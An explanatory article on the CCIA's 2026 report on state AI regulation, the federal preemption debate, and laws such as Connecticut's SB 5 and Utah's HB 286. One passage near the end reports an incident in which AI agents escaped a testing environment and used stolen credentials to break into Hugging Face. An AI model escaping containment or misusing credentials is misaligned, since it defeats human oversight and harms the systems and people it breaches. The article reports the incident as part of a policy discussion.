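# The CCIA's 2026 report on state AI regulation in the United States

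## What the report says and who wrote it

The *2026 Artificial Intelligence Landscape Report* is an overview of the artificial intelligence (AI) bills that came before US state legislatures in 2026. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), is a trade association of technology and communications companies that lobbies on state AI bills. CCIA announced the report on 1 December 2026, while Congress was considering whether federal law should override state AI rules.

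CCIA (2026) reported in its press release that nearly every state with an active 2026 legislative session had introduced legislation to regulate AI, and that the interest was bipartisan. Some bills set "guardrails", meaning safety duties for companies that build advanced AI models. Others concern chatbots and children's online safety, or call for digital watermarks, markings that show AI made a piece of content. Others cover digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice, image or likeness.

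CCIA lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states most active in advancing guardrails, but gives examples only for California and Illinois. California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas. Illinois passed a law requiring independent third-party audits of certain large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other states, not named in the release, pursued proposals that could make developers and digital services liable for what users do or what an AI system produces.

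In the rest of the release, CCIA argues that broad definitions, complex compliance rules and expansive liability will have unintended consequences for businesses, consumers and innovation, though it grants that the proposals address legitimate concerns. It also objects to differences between states' definitions, duties and enforcement standards, which it says can raise costs and create legal uncertainty for companies that operate across state lines. Critics of state regulation call these differences a "patchwork". CCIA expects legislative activity to continue in 2027 but does not name states or bills. Megan Stokes, its state policy director, concludes that "a consistent national approach is essential".

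Readers can check public records to see whether nearly every legislature took up an AI bill. The claims about harm to innovation are harder to test, and the release includes little evidence for them. It contains no count of bills or laws, no cost figure and no example of a company facing conflicting rules in two states.

### CCIA and its reasons for publishing

CCIA describes itself as an international, not-for-profit association that has promoted "open markets, open systems, and open networks" for more than 50 years. It says its members employ more than 1.6 million workers and invest more than $100 billion in research and development. Those totals indicate the size of the industry behind CCIA, but not CCIA's own budget or which companies fund it. The release names no members, though CCIA lists them on its website. Its president, Matt Schruers, is a lawyer who joined from private practice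 in 2005. On the day of the announcement, he was due to speak in Washington on a panel about state AI laws and federal power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

CCIA publishes such overviews every year, on several subjects. In the previous AI edition, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CCIA explained that legislators often borrow bills from other states, so reviewing one year's bills helps to prepare for the next year's "policy engagements". It singled out the need to be ready for policies that could threaten innovation and the digital economy. The overview is therefore partly a planning document for lobbying, and the 2025 edition closes with a table of CCIA's own lobbying on AI bills in twelve states. For California alone, the table lists seven bills and eleven dates of activity between March and August. The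 only support it records is for amendments to a New Hampshire bill.

That purpose also affects how CCIA describes the bills. In 2025 it attached a short verdict, headed "Impact", to each kind of bill. It said that guardrail bills "could stifle innovation", that watermarking bills often miss the core issue because people can easily remove the marks, and that deepfake bills often wrongly put liability on companies instead of the people who misuse the technology. Only the creation of study groups and task forces got a plainly favorable verdict, and it is also the only kind of measure that places no duties on companies. This doesn't make CCIA's facts wrong, but a reader should consider the list of bills separately from the verdicts.

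### From bill to law

The release is mostly about bills that legislators introduced, and most bills never become law. In a typical state, a bill goes first to a committee, which may hold a hearing and rewrite the text. Both chambers must then pass the same version (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, usually only with a large majority.

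Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), a broad AI law that CCIA fought, is an example of this sequence. According to the official history of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the bill went to the General Law Committee on 4 February. The committee held a public hearing on 4 March and approved a substitute text on 16 March. The Judiciary and Appropriations committees approved the bill in April. The Senate amended and passed it on 21 April, the House passed the same version on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 27 May.

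CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The introduction of bills in nearly every state is therefore good evidence that legislators are interested in AI, but weak evidence of how much new law companies have to obey.

The phrase "with an active 2026 legislative session" excludes Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, which hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The 2025 edition includes bills from Montana, Nevada and Texas, so the bill totals for 2025 and 2026 cover different sets of legislatures.

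In legal terms, the *developer* of an AI system builds the model, while the *deployer* offers it to the public or uses it to make decisions. If a bank licenses a language model for the chat window on its website, the AI company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. In its 2025 edition, CCIA argued that neither should be liable for the harmful acts of users, and that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the damage. It also accepted that users should not be responsible for flaws that someone deliberately built into a model.

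A *private right of action* lets individuals sue over a breach of the law. Without one, only the state can enforce the law, usually through the attorney general. The difference matters a great deal to companies because an attorney general's office has limited staff and picks its cases, while a private right of action allows every affected person to sue. Supporters of private suits cite the same difference as the reason to allow them. Some laws add statutory damages, a sum set by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of a loss. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, one California law has both features and also requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

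*Preemption* is the overriding of state law by federal law. Only Congress or a federal court can preempt state law, and an executive order cannot do so by itself, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, a guide for company lawyers. Congress can set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more than federal law does, or a floor, which sets minimum duties and lets states go further. One House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has taken both forms. The version introduced in July set a ceiling that would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in matters such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would set a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. States could then add their own audit rules, and companies would still face rules that differ by state.

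### What changed since the 2025 edition

CCIA announced the 2025 edition on 20 November 2025. Its main finding was almost the same as in 2026. Nearly every state had considered AI measures, which CCIA (2025) said raised concerns about an "emerging patchwork". CCIA sorted the bills into six groups: safety guardrails, access controls and chatbots, watermarking, deepfakes, digital replicas, and study groups. Four of these recur in the 2026 release, which also lists children's online safety separately instead of as part of the chatbot group. The release doesn't mention deepfakes or study groups, but it introduces its list with "including", so the report itself may still cover them.

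The states CCIA highlighted differ more. In 2025 it named California, New Hampshire and New York. In 2026 it named California and New York again, but replaced New Hampshire with Illinois and Massachusetts. The two lists aren't directly comparable, because CCIA included New Hampshire in 2025 for a single chatbot bill it had lobbied on, while the 2026 list is about activity on guardrails.

The bill data in the 2025 edition ran to 30 September 2025 and included bills carried over from 2024. The 2026 release gives no cut-off date. The date matters because a governor may decide on a bill months after the legislature passes it. The 2025 edition lists New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, as a bill that the legislature had passed and that CCIA wanted the governor to veto. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz now lists it among the major new AI laws of 2025. Two other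 bills in the edition, California's AB 1064, on children's access to companion chatbots, and SB 11, on digital replicas, were both vetoed, according to the law firm Steptoe's tracker (2026).

CCIA expected California and New York to keep building on their existing AI laws in 2026, and its own release a year later puts both among the most active states. It did not foresee that Illinois would join them in enacting rules for frontier developers, which Illinois had done by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CCIA also thought that Connecticut and Florida could introduce AI and chatbot liability bills. Connecticut did, and one of them became SB 5, but the 2026 release mentions neither Connecticut nor Florida.

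The remaining forecast was less accurate. CCIA predicted that such bills would meet resistance from "various stakeholders and legislators" over free speech, lost growth, lost jobs and compliance costs. Industry did resist, but legislators mostly did not, at least on chatbots. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted fourteen states under one party's full control, eight Republican and six Democratic, that enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws in 2026, up from two the year before.

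In 2025 Stokes asked for state legislation that was "precise, risk-based, and workable in practice". In 2026 she again asked for targeted safeguards but also called for a national approach. The change was more of emphasis than of position, since Wagener had already estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

### New Hampshire: a bill amended

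CCIA presents New Hampshire as a success. The original draft of House Bill 143, a 2025 bill on AI chatbots and liability, contained a private right of action. CCIA sent written comments and testified against that draft in April, then returned in May to support the amendments. In the 2025 edition of its report, CCIA says it worked with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors to remove the private right of action and "other unclear provisions".

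This account comes from CCIA, whose own documents are not entirely consistent. The narrative refers to HB 143, but the lobbying table in the same edition lists the work under SB 263. CCIA's press release doesn't mention the private right of action, and it credits "stakeholders" in general with several improvements. It is easy to believe that CCIA lobbied for the change, but less clear how much its lobbying affected the result. The case does show what CCIA will accept, since it dropped its opposition to a chatbot bill once amendments removed the provisions it disliked most. It also said it was ready to engage on similar bills elsewhere, naming Connecticut and Florida.

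### Connecticut: a law signed over CCIA's objections

In Connecticut, CCIA supported the goal of SB 4, a consumer privacy bill, and proposed amendments (CCIA, 2026). In a letter to legislators dated 27 March, it opposed outright HB 5312, which would have let victims of AI-made intimate images sue (CCIA, 2026). The largest of the three disputes was over SB 5.

SB 5 is less a single scheme than a bundle of separate rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, with start dates from October 2026 to January 2028. The first took effect on 1 October, as reported by Lockhart (2026), in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*. Its main requirements are these:

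- Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must detect clear signs of a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refer the user to help. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.
- Frontier developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks, and the largest must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027.
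- Employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, for systems deployed from October 2027. They need not carry out risk assessments, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight point out.
- Providers of certain generative AI systems must attach provenance data, a record of where content came from, to the audio, images and video their systems make, according to the National Law Review.
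- Social media companies must verify ages and obtain a parent's permission before showing minors an addictive algorithmic feed, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

The attorney general alone enforces most of this, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The sections on AI subscriptions and on the basic duties for companions state that they create no private right of action. Connecticut's legislators thus gave companies much of what CCIA had sought in New Hampshire on enforcement, its main concern there.

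In its letter for the 4 March hearing, CCIA (2026) still opposed the bill, calling the draft "an unworkable regulatory framework" and asking the committee to pause it. In part of the letter, CCIA argues against AI-specific law in general, because consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already apply to AI and detailed rules become outdated. For example, it argues that if legislators had written two-factor authentication (confirming a password with a second step) into law, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer and secure way to log in. Most of the letter, however, is about the bill's drafting, and much of that criticism can be checked against the text the governor signed.

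CCIA's first complaint was that vague definitions of terms such as "frontier developer" would cover too much, including customer-service chat functions, workplace software and accessibility tools. The enacted text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) offers little support for this claim. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or intends to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than any company would use just to add a chat window to its website. A "large" frontier developer must also belong to a corporate group with yearly revenue above $500 million.

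The complaint about companion chatbots was stronger in principle, since a loose definition could cover a customer-service bot, but the enacted definition has seven exclusions. These include business chatbots for customer service or productivity that are not marketed as companions, video-game characters with limited conversation, simple voice assistants and narrow task-specific tools. The last exclusion distinguishes developers from deployers. It exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the company does not solely determine how the model reaches users.

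Legislators changed the notice requirements in the direction CCIA wanted. The March draft, as CCIA quoted it, required operators to remind users at least once an hour that they were talking to an AI. CCIA objected that people learn to ignore such messages, as they do cookie banners. The signed law keeps the hourly reminder only for minors, sets a three-hour interval for adults, and lets operators show one permanent written notice instead. These rules apply only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Nothing in the public record ties the changes to CCIA's letter in particular.

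Other CCIA objections are stronger. CCIA warned that a duty to detect suicidal thoughts might push companies to monitor private conversations continuously. The enacted wording is narrower than the draft phrases CCIA quoted, since it covers only expressions "clearly indicating" a risk, but an operator can hardly find those without automatically scanning everything users write. CCIA also called the phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" subjective. The phrase remains in the law's whistleblower section, where it now applies only to dangers from a "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The civil penalty for breaking that section is at most $1,000 per violation, a small sum for any company able to train a model that could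 pose such a risk.

CCIA's remaining objection was that one more state law would add to the differences between states, which no redrafting could fix. One heading in its March letter reads "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". CCIA repeated that sentence word for word on 7 May, when it asked Governor Lamont to veto the amended bill. By then the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, had asked for a veto a day before CCIA did and also complained of a fragmented patchwork.

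Governor Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill. CCIA had told the committee that a state puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it regulates broadly without a federal framework. Lamont and the bill's other authors instead saw the lack of a federal law as a reason for the state to act. When he announced the signing, Lamont said that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing".

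## Three views on who should regulate AI

In May 2025, a year before he signed SB 5, Governor Lamont shared CCIA's worry about differing state laws, saying, "I just worry about every state going out and doing their own thing." Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, quoted the remark to a House subcommittee that September as a reason for Congress to override state AI laws. Lamont may still have held this view when he signed SB 5, since a governor can prefer one national law and still sign a state law while Congress passes none.

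Most people in the dispute say they want some federal law, but they disagree about what should then happen to state laws and what states may do in the meantime. Some want a single national standard that displaces state law, while others want states to stay free to legislate. A third option is a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in force. Many state officials want freedom to act now and a federal floor later.

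### One national standard

People who want a single standard reason roughly as follows:

1. A company trains an AI model once and offers it across the country, so a state that regulates how companies build models regulates them for everyone.
2. Either a few large states will set the rules for all, or companies will face many rules that differ.
3. Following those rules costs money, and small firms can least afford it.
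4. The United States is competing with China for leadership in AI, which makes delay more expensive.
5. Congress should therefore set the rules for AI development and stop states from adding their own.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has made the fullest case about training. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Frazier (2025) told the same subcommittee that AI companies cannot afford fifty different training runs, each of which may last for months. He contrasted AI models with pork, which the Supreme Court considered in 2023 when it let California ban sales of pork from pigs raised under certain conditions. Frazier argued that the California law did not force producers elsewhere to change their whole process or the product itself, whereas a state's AI mandates would change the model, and the whole country would have to use the result.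 He also objected that people cannot vote out legislators in another state, and that a large economy gives a state no authority over anyone else's residents.

This argument is strongest against laws that dictate how a company trains a model. It is weaker against duties to publish a safety plan, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, because a company can carry these out without a second training run. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) replies that such duties also affect companies in other states. A developer can't publish a safety statement that covers only one state, so a New York disclosure law would affect the internal practices of a company in Seattle or Austin.

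Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and are mainly concerned about startups and open-source developers, which they call "Little Tech". They point out that a large company may have hundreds of lawyers, while a startup often lacks even a general counsel. Startups also often can't raise prices to cover the cost of compliance, because the leading AI companies offer free versions of their products. And a developer that releases a model openly can't avoid that cost by leaving a state, because it can't control where other people use the model.

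As evidence, Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. This suggests that compliance hurts small companies more, but the law applies across the whole European Union, so the study doesn't measure the effect of differences between jurisdictions. A demanding federal law could hurt small companies in the same way.

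The complaint about large states comes mainly from Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. When he testified, almost 50 AI bills were pending in California and more than 130 in New York. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told the subcommittee. He added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He also cited precedents in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety, where Congress has overridden state rules, and he credits Congress's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s with making American technology companies dominant.

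CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made the case more cautiously on the December panel. He warned that some services could withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He also gave an example of conflicting requirements, which CCIA's press release does not. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information needed to do so. The example concerns online services in general, not the training of AI models, but the conflict is a real one for any chatbot company with young users.

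President Trump's main argument is the rivalry with China. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), he considers it too risky to let states complicate the rules for an industry that is spending trillions of dollars. In July 2025 he called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". But if speed matters as much as he says, a burdensome federal rule would be as harmful as a burdensome state one, so the China argument supports light regulation at least as much as uniform regulation.

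### How much a national standard should require

Supporters of a single standard disagree about what it should contain. The White House framework of March 2026 asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast reported, but also urged Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Trump has gone further, calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" and saying that the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president, according to Gehrke (2026) in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

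Thierer would accept either a moratorium, which freezes state laws, or a statute that overrides particular kinds of state law. With either one, he says, Congress could also consider "light-touch" rules such as transparency requirements or tailored liability, but he treats these as optional. Frazier expects more of Congress. He describes AI-assisted bioweapons as a national danger and wants federal lawmakers to take on the regulatory tasks with nationwide consequences.

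The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have both frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

CCIA's own position on this point is unclear. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said on the panel, adding that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. He did not reject audits, but said that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In March he had welcomed the White House framework's urgency while warning that "an overly restrictive approach" might invite legal challenge. These remarks do not commit CCIA to a particular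 set of federal duties.

A national standard, as these writers describe it, would leave some state AI laws in place. Thierer, Frazier, and Perault and Ramaswamy all distinguish the development of a model from its use. Congress would govern development, and states could still punish people who use AI for fraud, discrimination or other harm within their borders. States would also decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI. The White House has said that it won't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Thierer would limit states more than the word "development" suggests, since he would also override state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments.

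### Freedom for states to act

Congress has passed no general AI law, as both supporters and opponents of state action accept. Perault and Ramaswamy, who are among the opponents, report that in 2024 Congress enacted no laws governing AI, while states enacted more than 100. Supporters argue that states have long protected consumers and children and need no new federal permission to do so. They also argue that because nobody yet knows which AI rules work, it is better to try several than to commit to one. They conclude that states should legislate now and that Congress should not stop them, least of all before it has something to replace their laws.

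In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) calls states "regulators of first resort" in areas of technology where Congress has been slow. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California defended that role even as he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress."

Republicans have made the same case, at some political risk. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google salesperson, introduced HB 286 in 2026. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly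 users and that minors could foreseeably access. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

On 12 February the White House told the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Voters consider many things in a primary, so the result can't be read as their judgment on AI policy, but resisting the White House evidently did not end his career. He plans to bring the bill back.

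On the panel, Fiefia proposed that states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. HB 286 does not fit neatly into that division, because it covered the largest developers and their safety plans. It makes more sense as a substitute for a federal law that does not yet exist. Fiefia also objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

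Many other legislators share that objection. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze in the Great American AI Act. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state laws. They feared that even a freeze limited to AI development would give companies grounds to challenge laws about other things.

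Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on audits of frontier developers almost unanimously, despite Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that people in Illinois are "pretty independent."

Governors have also organized. In October, Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, announced a bipartisan group on AI, with Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, as his partner. Moore said that without leadership from the White House and Congress, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands", according to Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. Governors of the two parties were not always acting on the same problem. In the month before the announcement, the Democratic governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had taken steps to set standards for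 the technology. Sloan's Republican examples, Spencer Cox of Utah and Greg Abbott of Texas, concern limits on data centers.

Not all Democrats favor state action, either. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law in 2024 while voicing strong doubts about it. He later endorsed the idea of a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

### Are states good laboratories?

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase common in this debate. The idea is usually traced to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Other states and Congress can then copy what succeeds and avoid what fails.

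Critics say that AI regulation does not meet the condition about risk to the rest of the country. If companies everywhere adopt the strictest state's rules, people everywhere become part of that state's experiment. Thierer cites a further problem, which the legal scholar Dan Burk described in a 1997 article about internet regulation. A state cannot test lighter rules if companies are already following the stricter ones, so no one can compare the two approaches to see which works better.

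The objection applies more strongly to some kinds of law than to others. Connecticut's requirement that employers disclose their use of AI in employment decisions has little effect on an employer in Ohio, but a rule about how companies train frontier models affects anyone who uses those models. Most critics would leave states free to regulate the use of AI, so they dispute the laboratory argument mainly as it applies to laws on developers.

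Frazier argues that states learn little from an experiment unless someone measures the result. He asks them to write sunset clauses (provisions under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it), review laws after they take effect and commission frequent independent evaluations. He wants states to begin with measures that don't regulate AI tools themselves, such as training for users and standards for what state agencies buy.

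Utah has come closest to setting up a literal laboratory for AI regulation. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "Learning Laboratory" program, which lets companies sign temporary agreements that relax certain rules while they test AI applications in the state. Kohler notes that this encourages companies as well as legislators to experiment.

Laws against algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats groups of people unfairly, have a messier history. Connecticut senator James Maroney convened a working group of more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states. That effort led to a Connecticut bill, SB 2, which became the template for Colorado's 2024 law. Governor Ned Lamont stopped the bill in Connecticut by threatening to veto it. Colorado's legislators postponed their law in 2025, before it had taken effect. By June 2026, according to ABC News,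 state lawmakers had retreated from such wide-ranging bills and were proposing narrower ones.

Supporters of state action can fairly say that states corrected themselves before most of them had copied the Colorado model. Critics can answer that companies had to prepare for a law that the state's own governor disliked. By the time the law was postponed, legislators had learned from drafting, lobbying and veto threats, but they had not seen the law in practice. The case for states as laboratories depends on learning from laws that have taken effect.

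### A federal floor

Supporters of a floor accept part of each of the other arguments. They agree that some dangers are national and that people in every state deserve basic protection, even in states that pass no AI law. They also hold that states can react faster than Congress to new harms and have already tried many of the rules a federal law would need. They conclude that Congress should set minimum duties for the whole country and leave stronger state laws in force.

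If Congress required frontier developers to report serious incidents within thirty days and Utah required reports within fifteen, as HB 286 would have done, a federal ceiling would cancel Utah's deadline. Under a federal floor, Utah's deadline would remain in force, and a company could satisfy both laws by reporting within fifteen days.

Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, defends a demanding version of this idea. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On the panel, Butler said that Congress should find the strongest protections states have adopted and match them in national law. He would rely on *conflict preemption*, the ordinary rule that federal law prevails over a state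 law that contradicts it, so Congress would not need a special clause against state AI laws.

Some elected officials have taken a similar position. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, signed the state's frontier law in July and said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation. Dougherty (2026) notes in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the law was modeled on bills from California and New York. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on the June draft that would have frozen state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, however, she was proposing what she called "floor preemption".

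In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with findings made public. They also insisted that any law preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). The Illinois office describes the coalition as bipartisan, but *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes it as "including a Republican", which suggests that it leaned heavily toward one party.

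Other officials have asked for a national framework without making clear that they mean a floor. Virginia's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, wrote to congressional leaders in September that there was too much at stake to leave regulation to private companies. She has set up a state task force on AI, but says that some elements "have to happen on a national level" (Office of Virginia Governor, 2026, *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails*). Cox, a Republican, has asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, similar to those in the Utah bill that the White House opposed.

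On 22 November a bipartisan council of governors issued recommendations, partly to clarify state and federal roles (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026), the governors want a federal framework for national risks, while states protect consumers, workers and children. This divides authority by subject rather than setting a federal minimum that states can exceed, and a strict version could leave frontier models to Congress alone. Frazier might accept much of this division, though he and the governors could still disagree about which risks count as national.

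One objection to a floor is that companies would still face rules that differ by state. Butler answers that a sufficiently strong federal law would provide a common standard. That is plausible for the first year or two. But if Fiefia is right that three years is a lifetime in AI, legislators will soon find new risks that the federal law doesn't cover. The differences between states will then grow again, which supporters of a floor would consider an advantage.

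### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how much state law there is. Advocates of a national standard often cite the number of bills introduced. Most bills fail, but they still give companies some indication of what to expect.

People also disagree about how far the laws differ. Thierer expects dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI and "consequential decision", and notes that bills already define "artificial intelligence" differently. But legislators often copy one another. HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If one law is simply stricter than another, a company can obey both by following the stricter one, as with the reporting deadlines. If two laws contradict each other, as Schruers says some age-verification and privacy rules do, a company cannot obey both, however much it spends. The complaint that California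 sets the rules for everyone also needs different evidence from the complaint that companies face fifty sets of rules. To the extent that companies follow California everywhere, they have a single standard, though the rest of the country did not choose it.

The cost of these differences is also disputed. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA's estimate of the savings from preemption depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. A useful estimate would separate the cost of *differing* rules from the cost of having rules at all, since a national standard with real duties would remove only the first. It would also count the harm that state laws prevent. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that these laws prevent much, because a malicious developer could complete all the required paperwork and still release something dangerous. Supporters of reporting duties hope that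 disclosure will let regulators and the public find dangers in time.

The views on liability differ over both facts and values. CCIA wants rules that "hold appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct", and Perault and Ramaswamy prefer general laws aimed at the people who use AI to do harm. Such laws work well against a fraudster who clones someone's voice, but less well for the incident at the center of the attorneys general's letter, because no customer had misused a product. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of open-source AI software. The attorneys general blamed companies' practice of training such agents by rewarding them for reaching goals. Frazier would regulate that kind of training too, but only through federal law.

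The remaining question is whether Congress would adequately replace the state laws it displaced. Spanberger has accused the federal government of "absolute negligence" on AI, and Moore criticized Congress for leaving Washington before the midterm elections without acting. When the House draft with its three-year freeze appeared in June, a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, even with its audits. People who expect a strong federal law have less to lose from preemption than people who expect a weak law or none.

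People who agreed on all these facts would still have to decide which mistake they would rather risk. Perault and Ramaswamy say federal inaction is not "a blank check" for states. They think a gap in federal law may be better than a state law that binds people who never voted for it. Moore and Fiefia see the same gap as a reason for states to act, because their constituents are exposed to the technology in the meantime.

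## How much state regulation grew, and how bipartisan it was

The headline on CCIA's press release refers to "expanding" state regulation. Its evidence for growth is that nearly every state in session introduced an AI bill in 2026. But CCIA had reported much the same for 2025, so the share of states had little room to grow. Counts of bills and laws are a better measure of growth, and for 2026 the two counts support different conclusions.

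### More bills, but perhaps not more laws

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 in 2026. Engine speaks for startups and shares CCIA's worry about differing rules, but its count supports CCIA's factual claim. Only 46 states hold regular sessions in even-numbered years, so nearly every state in session took up AI. The total rose even though Texas, which was active on AI in 2025, had no regular session in 2026.

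Some of the increase may come from bills carried over from 2025, since most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the 1,500 bills as "under consideration", which could include older ones.

The number of new AI laws did not rise with the number of bills, at least in the first half of 2026. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025 and 159 laws in 46 states by the end of 2025. The center's director, Scott Babwah Brennen, published the comparison in Tech Policy Press.

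The drop in the number of states was partly predictable. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) had pointed out in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that four legislatures would not hold regular sessions in 2026, that others would have shorter ones, and that the midterm elections might distract legislators. The four legislatures without regular sessions can account for at most four of the ten missing states. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of the rest, though the states without a new law do not look obviously different from those with one. Ten of the 21 states without a law were still in session on 1 July. Even if all ten enacted one, the 2026 total would be 39 states, seven fewer than in 2025, unless a special session added another.

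The number of laws could still match 159, but states would have to enact 50 more after 1 July, compared with the 38 they enacted in the second half of 2025. California alone considered 96 AI-related bills in 2026 and passed a little under half of them, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. Governor Newsom signed several by his deadline of 30 September. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on bills about chatbots, content labels, pricing and jobs, so the 2026 total is not yet final.

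Even if states passed fewer AI laws in 2026 than in 2025, the total amount of regulation would still have grown, because most earlier laws remain in force. In that sense, CCIA is right that state regulation expanded in 2026, but the counts so far do not show that it expanded faster than in 2025.

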